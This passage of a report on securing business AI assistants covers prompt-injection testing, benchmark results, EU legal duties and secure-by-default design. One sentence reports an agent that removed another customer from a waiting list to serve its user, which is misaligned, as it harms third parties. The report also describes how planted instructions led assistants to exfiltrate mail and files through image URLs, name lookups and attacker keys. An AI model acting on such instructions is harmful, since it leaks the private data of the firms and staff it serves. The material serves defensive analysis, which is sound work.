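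3. State the properties to check, precisely enough that a test could prove them false. For example, the contents of the pricing folder can't leave the firm unless an employee approves the exact message.
4. Review permissions. A notice from the US standards agency NIST in the Federal Register (2026) mentions least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs, among the controls that organisations already apply to agents. Here the firm would close the pricing folder to staff who don't use it and remove the texting tool from most accounts.
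5. Attack a copy of the deployment that holds an invented price list with distinctive figures. Testers revise the attacks that come close, and they inspect the receiving phone or mailbox and any traffic they can see. The assistant's own account isn't enough, since ChatGPT told Check Point's test user that no data had left.
6. Monitor the live deployment. The firm can plant a tempting file that no employee has any reason to open, and set an alarm for whenever somebody's account reads it.
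7. Decide in advance what will trigger a new check, such as a new connector, a folder that outsiders can now write to, a new model or a published attack on the product. Providers don't announce every change, so the firm also needs a fixed date for the next check.

A careful administrator could do most of this without knowing how to attack a language model. Only the fifth step needs a specialist.

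Finding a security weakness doesn't always stop a business from adopting a product. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), an interviewee at a medium-sized business said its new customer database didn't support multi-factor authentication. The interviewee had pointed this out during the set-up, but the business adopted the database anyway.

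### How testers measure resistance

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at a realistic test, and researchers later used it to test CaMeL and Randori. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the attacker succeeded. The benchmark does not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the assistant might fool the judge too.

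Their standard attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases against GPT-4o, then a leading model. Using the correct names of the user and the model raised this only to 47.7%, but a wrong guess at either name cut it to about 23%. A tester who gets such details wrong could therefore make a deployment look twice as safe as it is. Results also varied greatly by task, with attacks succeeding 92% of the time in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled much of the text the tools returned.

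Such scores can quickly become outdated. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then among the most resistant on AgentDojo, and the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute next developed attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tried them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time.

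CAISI also tested attacks with five different goals, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when it tried each attack 25 times instead of once. The goals differed greatly in difficulty, which limited the gain from repetition. Attacks often got the assistant to download and run a malicious program, but rarely succeeded in stealing large amounts of data. A firm should therefore decide how much risk it will accept for each kind of harm, because an average could hide the one that matters most.

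In 2026 researchers automated much of the work of inventing attacks. Cato's team, for example, used AI agents to find ReLeak. *SIR* (2026) describes a system for attacking assistants that operate a computer. One language model writes injections, works out why they failed and saves the lessons for later attempts. The developers count an attack as successful only if the assistant executes the harmful command while still pursuing the user's task, and they check this with ordinary code.

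*AutoPI* (2026) presents a method that turns a benchmark's fixed attacks into adaptive ones and searches for attacks that differ substantially from each other. That variety addresses the problem the Waterloo researchers found, where an automated tool kept rewording one successful trick. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes another automated attacker and cites several more from the same year. An integrator who tests with a fixed list of old injections is now well behind the published methods, and probably behind some attackers.

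Human contests continue alongside the automated tools. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its public competition several times, most recently in August, and is running a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agent products already in use. The second contest is closer to what a customer needs because it includes the software around the model, but contestants still attack the product as the provider set it up, without the customer's connectors.

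Testers have no obvious stopping point. In the first competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate as contestants made more attempts. If contestants had been running out of ideas, the rate should have fallen.

### What a clean result proves

If the firm's testers try 300 attacks and all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which is 4.9% when *p* is 1%, just below the 5% that a 95% confidence level allows. More generally, *n* attempts without a success give an upper bound of about 3/*n*.

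Suppose the 500 staff receive 50,000 outside messages a day, the assistant reads them all, and one in 10,000 is hostile. That makes five hostile messages a day. If 1% of them succeed, the firm would suffer about one breach every 20 days. A real firm would have to replace these assumptions with its own figures.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on success rate | Breaches if the true rate equals the bound |
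|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | One every 2 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | One every 20 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 200 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every 5.5 years |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero. But under these assumptions, the firm would need about 5,500 failed attacks in a row to rule out more than one breach a year.

Repeats of the same attack provide much less evidence, as with the 720 attempts on Claude Code. If a team tries each of ten messages 30 times, and each message either always works or never does, the upper bound is 26%.

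The bound gives almost no assurance against an attacker who adapts, because it assumes that hostile messages resemble a random sample of the attacks in the test. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always works and the others never do. A test of 300 random wordings would miss it 97% of the time, and the testers would correctly conclude that the average success rate is below 1%. But an attacker who privately tries 50,000 wordings on the same assistant will almost certainly find one that works. If that attacker then sends all five of the day's hostile messages using that wording, they will all succeed.

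Passing ordinary attack tests is thus reasonable evidence that the deployment resists careless and copied attacks. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% is a reason not to conclude more than that.

### Testing the software instead of the model

The firm can get much stronger evidence about a rule that ordinary software enforces. Suppose the rule is that the runtime monitor withdraws the texting tool once the assistant has read the supplier portal. To test this, an employee can ask the assistant to read a portal page and then text the invented price list to an outside phone. If the monitor blocks the message even when the user plainly asks for it, and applies the same rule to every call, rewording a planted instruction shouldn't help an attacker.

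The employee has to confirm that the monitor blocked the message and that the model didn't decline to send it, because a model that declines today may comply after an update. Some products may also treat the employee's request as approval and send the message, in which case the firm needs a more elaborate test. A successful block shows only that the monitor covers the route the employee tried. ChatGPT's sandbox, for example, blocked direct connections but let data out through domain-name lookups.

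AgentDojo tested a restriction of this kind, in which the model chose the tools it needed before reading any outside text and could not use the others afterwards. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, because many tasks only required reading while the attack required sending something. The defence couldn't help in the 17% of cases where the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

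The firm can estimate its own version of that 17% without running any attacks, by listing the requests employees make most often and marking those that need both outside text and a tool that can send or change something. It can then have a specialist focus on the marked requests, or require an employee's approval for them.

### Whether results carry over to other deployments

Small firms would save a great deal if they could rely on tests others had run. Failures in one deployment do seem to predict failures in others. CAISI's new attacks, written for office tasks, also worked in the Slack, travel and banking settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular deployment. If a similar deployment fails a test, the firm should assume its own might fail too.

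Good results are less likely to carry over from one deployment to another. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on AgentDojo, placing identical malicious text either in the data a tool returned or in the tool's description, which the model receives before choosing a tool. Changing the location reversed the ranking of 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models.

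| Model | Attack success through returned data | Attack success through the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Most tests use only returned data. A firm that used one to choose between these two models would pick Gemini 3 Flash, a bad choice if its employees install MCP servers from strangers. But such large differences were unusual. For half the models, this kind of test understated the risk by 1.4 percentage points or less.

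Some defences in the study also worked better than others outside the conditions of the original test. Spotlighting and repeating the user's request protected well against malicious data but much less against malicious descriptions, while a tool filter worked against both. This is a further reason to prefer tool restrictions over prompt wording, though the study used fixed attacks, and an adaptive attacker might have done better against all the defences.

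Shared results can still help a firm decide what to test first. Sakib and colleagues used results from three of the four settings to predict which location would be more dangerous for a given model in the fourth, and were right 76.9% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that public comparisons can also help a firm choose a model. In both cases, the firm still needs to check its own folders and tools, which no outside tester has seen.

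### How many organisations test, and what it costs

Surveys disagree about how many organisations check their AI tools at all. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations reported a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations surveyed, 40% review their tools periodically and 24% assess them once. A one-time assessment would miss connectors and shared folders added later, which cause much of the security trouble.

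The UK survey found far less. Of the businesses using AI, adopting it or considering it, 24% had practices or processes to manage its security risks, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no such plans. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports on a survey of just over 100 security leaders by the vendor SandboxAQ, in which 28% of organisations had done a full security assessment specific to AI.

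The two figures cover different populations, which probably explains much of the gap. The UK figure includes businesses that haven't bought anything yet, and most UK businesses are very small. The World Economic Forum treats employers with up to 1,000 staff as small, while a firm of 500 counts as large in the UK survey.

None of these figures measures how many organisations have attacked their own assistant. An "assessment" could be a questionnaire that the provider fills in. In the previous year, only 13% of UK businesses had carried out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into their systems. Most such tests probably don't involve an assistant, so the share of businesses that run adaptive attacks on one is likely to be very small.

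Some of the tools are free. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* lets anyone with basic programming skills run the benchmark against a chosen model with a few commands. But the benchmark tests the model in a simulated office with made-up tools, so it can't show whether the firm's own pricing folder is safe. Adapting such a benchmark takes expertise, and CAISI's staff spent several days just fixing and extending AgentDojo.

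The first Gray Swan competition gives a rough idea of what human attackers cost. Its prizes totalled $40,000 for 41 scenarios, or about $1,000 per scenario, excluding staff and computing. A firm with five important properties to check could perhaps afford similar prizes, but it would have to attract skilled people to a much smaller contest.

Suppose instead that a firm pays a specialist £10,000, an invented figure, for two weeks' work. That is £20 per employee at the firm of 500 and £1,000 per employee at a firm of ten. Past losses give managers little reason to spend it. DSIT and the Home Office found that the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and that only one in 20 medium or large businesses put it above £10,000. These figures cover all kinds of breach, mostly phishing, and the two departments say that their survey captures rare and very costly incidents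 poorly. Theft through an assistant may well be such an incident.

Small firms may be able to share a test. Many already pay an outside company to manage their security, including 44% of UK businesses in the smallest size group, and some of these companies organise penetration tests for their clients. Such a company could set up the same assistant with the same connectors for 100 clients, pay for one thorough test of that setup, and then check only permissions and shared folders at each client. In exchange, the clients would have less choice of tools.

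### Testing a product that someone else runs

A hosted assistant can change the day after a firm finishes testing it, and its name may stay the same. Anthropic, for example, used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for two successive models. CAISI found the second much more resistant than the first to known attacks. However, a new attack worked on the second model 81% of the time. A customer who reran an old set of attacks after the switch would have correctly recorded an improvement but missed this vulnerability.

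Model updates can greatly change test results. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Settings also affect results. Moonshot's Kimi K2 failed 30% of the time with thinking on and 35% with it off. A firm that reruns a small set of saved attacks every month should detect a sharp decline in resistance, but not a weakness to new techniques. A new model has less effect on the firm's tests of the runtime monitor, though the provider can also change the monitor without notice.

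Customers also can't use every method of attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapts two automated attack methods to assistants that use tools. One, GCG, needs the model's internal parameters, which customers of a hosted assistant don't have. They could develop attacks on an open model and try them on the product, but the paper notes significant barriers to transferring attacks from open models to the leading commercial ones. The other, TAP, needs only the model's responses. Most outside attackers face the same limits, so customers can still imitate them fairly well. Lacking the provider's logs is a bigger handicap, because without them customers often can't tell why an attack failed.

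A provider's terms of service may also restrict attacks on its systems. Planting a message in one's own test mailbox is unlikely to harm anyone, but running hostile code in the provider's sandbox to see what gets out could affect other customers. Microsoft credited the outside researchers who reported Reprompt, but a firm with no reputation in security research would be wise to get written permission before trying anything similar. If the provider refuses, the firm has to rely on the provider's own assurances or on an outside auditor whom the provider allows to test the system.

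### One certification: AIUC-1

Certification fits how large companies already choose suppliers. The share of large UK businesses that require suppliers to hold a security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year. One large business told interviewers that it insists on a scheme in which trained auditors test the supplier's systems, because it doesn't want to rely on suppliers' own reports.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the company AIUC. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards body BSI, describes adversarial testing combined with a structured audit, in which BSI examines the organisation's policies, processes and operational controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, AIUC first helps the applicant fix any gaps, then attacks the system as it runs in production to look for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe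 tool calls. The final audit evaluates the evidence.

This is considerably better than a questionnaire, because somebody attacks the working product. But AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants meet it and runs the attacks, so it has a commercial interest in satisfied applicants at every stage. arc42's *AIUC-1* points out that the standard is one small company's commercial initiative. The separate auditor is a useful safeguard, but a weak one if the auditor only reviews AIUC's test results without repeating any of the attacks.

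The scope of the certificate matters more to the firm of 500. Sensiba, which carries out these audits, begins by defining which product or agent it will assess. If the provider certifies its assistant, the test covers the provider's set-up, which probably excludes the firm's supplier portal and texting tool. If the firm certifies its own deployment, the certificate covers the combination the firm uses, but the firm has paid for a deployment check and will need another when the combination changes.

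A certificate would be most useful to the firm if it came with the full test report. The report would have to give the date, the model version, the connectors and permissions, the number of attempts, the harms testers looked for, and whether they revised attacks that failed. The firm could compare those details with its own inventory and pay a specialist to test only the differences.

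## What laws and official guidance ask of providers and integrators

Certificates such as AIUC-1 are voluntary, and so is the most detailed official advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in four other countries published on 1 May 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it is the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents. EU law is binding, but some of the most relevant duties don't apply yet, and others fit hosted assistants poorly.

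### The joint guidance of May 2026

The agencies divide their advice into four stages and name the main audience for each. In the text published by the Australian Signals Directorate, the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the division looks like this:

| Stage | Main audience | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity and few permissions; let people interrupt it |
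| Development | Developers and vendors | Validate inputs, filter out injections, attack the agent in a sandbox, log its actions by default |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Model the threats, start with little access and widen it gradually |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor everything the agent does, require approval for high-impact actions, run penetration tests |

For the firm of 500, the provider is both developer and vendor, and the firm is the operator. The agencies therefore ask mainly the provider to validate input. This suits a finished product better than Microsoft's training text, which leaves input validation to customers.

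The agencies use "secure by default" more narrowly than CISA does in its general doctrine. They mainly mean that an agent should fail safe by stopping and referring uncertain situations to a person. For example, an assistant might refuse to fill in a payment form when the bank details in an email differ from the firm's records. This default is useful, but it works only if the system detects the uncertainty, which did not happen in EchoLeak. The agencies also address their advice to vendors and operators together, without saying who should set the default when the vendor hasn't.

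The agencies give operators a long list of duties, including deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval rather than leaving that decision to the agent. They suggest requiring approval for deleting critical records and for sending data out of the network. They also describe an organisation that checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and inherits the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. This example supports repeated checks by the customer, though a vendor could have given the agent fewer permissions from the start.

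The most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this rules out connecting an agent to the finance director's mailbox, which is close to what providers advertise. It is less clear whether the advice covers an assistant that only answers questions, since the agencies distinguish agents from systems that produce text for people to use. An assistant that looks up what a supplier wrote about delivery dates is near the boundary, while one that can also send text messages is clearly an agent.

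In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice for individuals after an agent, with no attacker involved, removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they had asked for.

The agencies are cautious partly because they doubt current tests. They warn that evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real deployments. These gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If so, a provider's tests can't prove that an assistant is safe, and the firm's own tests can't justify connecting sensitive data. The agencies still recommend testing, which is consistent because tests find some flaws, and keeping to low-risk tasks limits the harm from those they miss. But "nearly impossible" seems too pessimistic for a rule that ordinary software enforces, such as blocking the texting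 tool after the assistant has read the supplier portal.

### Secure by default as a legal duty

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) will require manufacturers to supply products in a secure-by-default configuration and provide free security updates. This duty appears in Annex I, Part I, point 2(b), which cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, reproduces. Point 2(a) also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities.

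The exception is for tailor-made products. Recital 64, in the act's explanatory introduction, limits it to products fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business customer, where both sides have explicitly agreed to different terms. Although this is an interpretation, the wording strongly suggests that a provider selling the same assistant to thousands of firms could not rely on the exception merely because each firm chooses its own connectors.

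The EU Cyber Resilience Act doesn't specify what a secure default is for an assistant. The European Commission published guidance on the act on 27 July 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the guidance's approach to risk. Manufacturers have to measure risks against the level of security the act requires, not against their own risk tolerance or costs. If the available measures can't deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

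Under this duty, a provider that can't train its model to resist every prompt injection could not simply record the risk as accepted. It might have to withdraw outbound tools once the assistant has read a stranger's email, as Dongol's fence does. The provider might cite recital 55, which lets manufacturers justify not applying a requirement that is incompatible with the nature of the product. They must then address the risk another way, such as by restricting the product to trusted environments or informing users. An assistant that reads outside mail is not in a trusted environment, so the provider would probably warn users instead. If regulators accepted a warning, the duty would protect the firm much less.

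### Whether the act covers an online assistant

The act covers "products with digital elements", which include software together with any remote processing it needs to perform its functions. Whether the act covers an assistant therefore depends largely on how the customer receives it. The table follows the Commission's guidance as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains it, except for the last row, which applies recital 12.

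| What the customer uses | Covered? | How settled this is |
|---|---|---|
| An app installed on a phone or computer | Yes | Clear from the definition and the guidance |
| A browser extension | Yes | The Commission's reading |
| The provider's servers, where an installed app needs them | Yes | Clear in principle; the exact boundary is open |
| A website opened only in a browser | No, unless it supports a product's functions | The Commission's reading |
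| A model that another company runs and rents out | Probably not | Depends on who is responsible for developing the service |

Recital 11 supports the third row with the example of a mobile app that depends on a service the app's manufacturer developed. An assistant's app needs the servers that run the orchestrator and the model, so the act should cover those servers when the provider built them. If people also use the same servers through a browser, they would benefit too, although the act might not require that protection for them.

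Industry had wanted narrower coverage. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) argued that a cloud service supplier should not count as a manufacturer merely because its customers use the service to make products. DIGITALEUROPE represents technology companies, so it has an interest in narrower coverage, but the argument fits recital 12 fairly well. In February 2026, the law firm DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) also suggested that purely online services might fall outside the act.

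The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. However, Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that market surveillance authorities should consult the guidance so that they interpret the act consistently.

The provider of a purely online assistant still has legal obligations. Recital 12 refers to Directive (EU) 2022/2555, known as NIS2, which covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies. NIS2 requires these companies to manage security risks and report significant incidents, but has no equivalent rule about a product's default configuration. So the provider's duties could differ depending on whether an employee uses the assistant in an app or a browser tab, even if the same flaw affects both.

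### Customers, integrators and updates

The firm of 500 does not become a manufacturer by connecting an assistant to its own mail, because it isn't placing a product on the market. If a software company combines a rented model, connectors and its own interface into an installed product and sells it under its own name, it is the manufacturer of the whole product and must carry out due diligence on the components it bought. A free open-source assistant such as OpenClaw may be exempt from the manufacturer's duties if nobody makes money from it, although a company that sustains its development could have lighter duties as a "steward".

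Under the act, an update that counts as a "substantial modification" makes an existing product legally new, so the manufacturer has to assess its conformity again. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that materially changes data flows or adds externally reachable interfaces in ways the original risk assessment didn't foresee. Adding code execution or a new kind of connector to an assistant could qualify. Supporters of per-deployment verification want the firm deploying the assistant to check it again after such a change, and the act would require the provider to reassess it first.

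Manufacturers must also test their products regularly for as long as they support them, normally at least five years. Orrick points out that rerunning the same tests isn't enough, because manufacturers have to consider whether new threats require new tests. After EchoLeak, for example, a sensible new test would have checked whether each approved image site could relay data.

### The duty that already applies

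Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers must send an early warning to the national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. Jones Day notes that the duty also covers products already on the market.

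Recital 68 defines active exploitation as the work of a malicious actor and exempts flaws found through good-faith research. Researchers found the flaws in Copilot and ChatGPT, and none of them reported a real attack. On the public record, the reporting duty would not have covered any of these flaws, even the one that took eight months to repair. Regulators will learn from it about thefts that providers detect, but very little about flaws found before attackers use them.

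The 24-hour reporting period starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that exploitation has occurred. When ENISA's reporting platform opened, it did not record that time for exploited vulnerabilities, so regulators must rely on the manufacturer's own records to tell whether a report was late.

Article 64 of the act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main security duties. But no authority can use the act to fine a provider for an insecure default before December 2027. Companies also don't yet have an easy way to show compliance. A product that meets an officially cited "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply, but by late July 2026 the EU had cited none for this act.

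### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use, so an assistant generally qualifies if it scores job applicants but not if it answers questions about deliveries. The NCSC's example of prompt injection, a hidden line in a CV, is therefore close to the sort of attack that Article 15 addresses.

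An employer that uses such a system also has duties under Article 26, such as following the provider's instructions, assigning people to oversee the system and monitoring how it works. In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap. Under Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that act's security requirements also counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The risk assessment must then consider attempts by outsiders to change how the system behaves. The Commission may give further detail on how the acts fit together in later guidance.

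Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Since August 2025 their providers have had to test these models adversarially, reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Protecting a model from thieves does not stop it from giving a customer's mail to one. Mass theft through a widely used assistant is arguably a systemic risk, but Article 55 concerns the model, and many of the flaws in Copilot were in ordinary code around it.

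### Liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. It treats software as a product even when customers use it online, so the distinction between app and browser matters much less here. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It is debatable how that date applies to a hosted assistant that was already on sale and changes every week.

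Several provisions favour the injured person. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update under the manufacturer's control or the lack of a necessary security update. A criminal's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes either.

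Yet the directive does little about stolen mail. Only individuals can claim, and the damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If a thief copies the firm's price list, the firm can't claim, because it isn't an individual and no data was destroyed or corrupted. Purely economic losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves. The directive would help more if an assistant followed a planted instruction and deleted someone's family photographs.

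### Voluntary standards from ETSI and NIST

ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, which grew out of a UK government code of practice. They require developers to test what they release, and the organisations that operate a system to test it before deployment with the developers' support. That support would help the firm of 500, which can't see the provider's filters or code. But the baseline is voluntary, so a provider doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

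In the United States, NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) lists it among the developments that will raise what is expected of companies, and advises companies to keep records of how they reduce risk. NIST's standards generally bind private companies only when a contract or another rule incorporates them.

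### Who owes what after a theft of mail

Suppose the firm of 500 is in an EU country and uses a standard hosted assistant with its default settings. In January 2027, a stranger's email causes the assistant to put messages from a personnel manager's mailbox into an image URL, and the messages reach the stranger's server without anyone clicking anything. They contain staff sick notes and a negotiation over prices.

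The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers the sick notes. The firm would normally be the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the provider would be the "processor", which handles it on the firm's behalf.

| Who owes the duty | To whom | What | Settled or interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Firm | Notice of the breach without undue delay (GDPR, Article 33) | Settled, if the provider is a processor |
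| Firm | Data protection authority | A report within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely (Article 33) | Settled |
| Firm | Affected staff | Notice, if the risk to them is high (Article 34) | Settled; medical details make a high risk likely |
| Firm and provider | People whose data they handle | Security appropriate to the risk (Article 32) | The duty is settled; what it requires for assistants is interpretation |
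| Provider | Incident-response team and ENISA | A warning within 24 hours of becoming aware (Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14) | Settled for an installed app; doubtful for a browser-only service |
| Provider | Firm | A secure-by-default configuration (Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I) | Not yet applicable |
| Provider | Firm | Compensation for the leaked price negotiation | Depends on the contract and national law |

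The final request could come from the provider's servers, so the firm may learn of the theft only when the provider tells it. The firm's 72-hour deadline starts when it becomes aware of the theft, so a provider that is slow to tell it delays everyone else.

Article 32 is the hardest part. The firm could not have fixed the image filter, and a provider that left a known kind of relay open would have trouble arguing that its security was appropriate. But the firm chose to connect the personnel manager's mailbox. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the assistant needed access to sick notes, and whether anyone had considered the risk. The joint guidance would support both questions, although it comes from five countries outside the EU and isn't EU law.

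In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, in case C-340/21. It held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, and that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. The ruling did not concern an AI assistant, but the same rule should apply to the firm. A dated threat model, a permissions review and test results could therefore help the firm in court, even if no test it could afford would have found the flaw. But a firm might collect documents for their legal value and neglect the checks that reduce harm.

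Staff could claim compensation under Article 82 for distress as well as financial loss. Either company can avoid liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. If both were responsible, a member of staff can recover the full amount from either, and the company that pays can then claim the other's share from it.

Neither the GDPR nor the Product Liability Directive is designed to compensate a company for a weaker position in a price negotiation, so the firm would have to rely on its contract to recover its own commercial loss. A customer of this size has probably accepted the provider's standard terms, which often cap what it can recover.

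The division changes if the messages went out through the texting tool that the firm itself had added. The firm would then find it harder to show that its measures were appropriate. It could still argue that the provider offered the tool in its catalogue and let it run without approval after the assistant had read outside text, but it is uncertain how much weight a court would give that argument.

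## What secure-by-default design would require of each side

From December 2027, EU law will require secure defaults, but it doesn't define them for AI assistants. The known attacks suggest what they should be, because each exploited a weakness that either the provider or the firm deploying the assistant could have fixed.

### What providers would have to do

1. *Leave connectors and memory off until somebody enables them.* ServiceNow automatically put new agents into one team, so customers had unsafe combinations they had never chosen. Memory needs the same caution because, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains, an agent reloads an instruction planted there each time it starts.
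2. *Close every outbound channel that isn't on a list.* This has to include image loading, name lookups and background services that open saved files, since data left Copilot or ChatGPT by each of these routes. The list should also limit what the assistant can do at each address. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers to work at all. In the flaw that researchers found, a planted file supplied an attacker's key to those servers, and Claude used it to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own token.
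3. *Withdraw risky tools once the assistant has read untrusted content.* This is Dongol's fence against theft by planted instructions, and the firm can't add one to a finished product.
4. *Ask people to approve exact contents instead of a tool.* In Dongol's example, permission to send one message let an injected message go out in its place. Loose approvals also confuse automatic checks. In most of the misses examined in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automatic check recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent.
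5. *Publish the assumptions behind each protection.* Microsoft and OpenAI both described a sandbox as closed when it wasn't. Willison (2026) complains that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.
6. *Give notice of changes.* A provider can replace the model or add a new way to send data overnight. Urgent repairs can't wait for a notice period, so a reasonable rule would let the provider remove abilities immediately but announce new ones in advance.
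7. *Supply logs and test access.* Isolation can blind the customer as well as contain the assistant. Companies' monitoring software can't see inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs code, and administrators can only export event logs afterwards. Anthropic also warns that after a successful injection, the log shows an ordinary authorised call. Useful logs would therefore record what the assistant had read before each call. Customers also need permission to attack a copy of their own deployment.

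### What integrators would have to do

The firm of 500 has a shorter list, and most of it is ordinary administration.

1. *Grant the least permission that works.* This applies to tools as well as to staff accounts. A tool that only needs to look up supplier records, for example, shouldn't be able to edit them.
2. *Keep private data away from open channels.* The firm could run two assistants, one with mail and files but no way to send anything out, and another that browses the live web but has no private data. Anthropic advises trying any remote tool from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first.
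3. *Name an owner of the risk.* Otherwise nobody has to consider how connectors requested by different people combine. The owner should receive the provider's notices, decide which remaining risks the firm accepts, and have the authority to refuse a connector.
4. *Check again after each change.* This covers changes to folder permissions and remote tools as well as to the assistant itself.

### Partial versions that already exist

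OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does the most to close outbound channels. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. With the mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and it can't download files or let code from its Canvas editor use the network. Users also lose deep research and agent mode, and their search results may be out of date or missing.

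ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is optional, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as unnecessary for most users. OpenAI's help article *Lockdown Mode* adds that data theft remains possible through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Personal users can also turn it off for one chat, so an instruction planted in memory during a protected chat might take effect in an unprotected one.

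If the firm of 500 had a managed ChatGPT workspace, Lockdown Mode would not automatically disable its connected apps. An administrator would have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against letting even a trusted app write anything unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result.

Google builds its main safeguards into Chrome's browsing agent, so users don't have to find a setting to turn them on. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. This model receives only a description of the action, so text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. The full design has separate lists for sites the agent can read and sites where it can also click and type, but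 Google first shipped a simpler version with only the second list.

Ordinary code enforces some of Chrome's limits. This code lets the agent open an address written by the model only if the address is already known and public, which makes it hard to hide stolen data in the address. It also requires confirmation before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites. But the checks on whether an action or a new site fits the task rely on models, which can make mistakes. The protections sometimes interrupt users, since the agent also tries to pause before purchases and messages.

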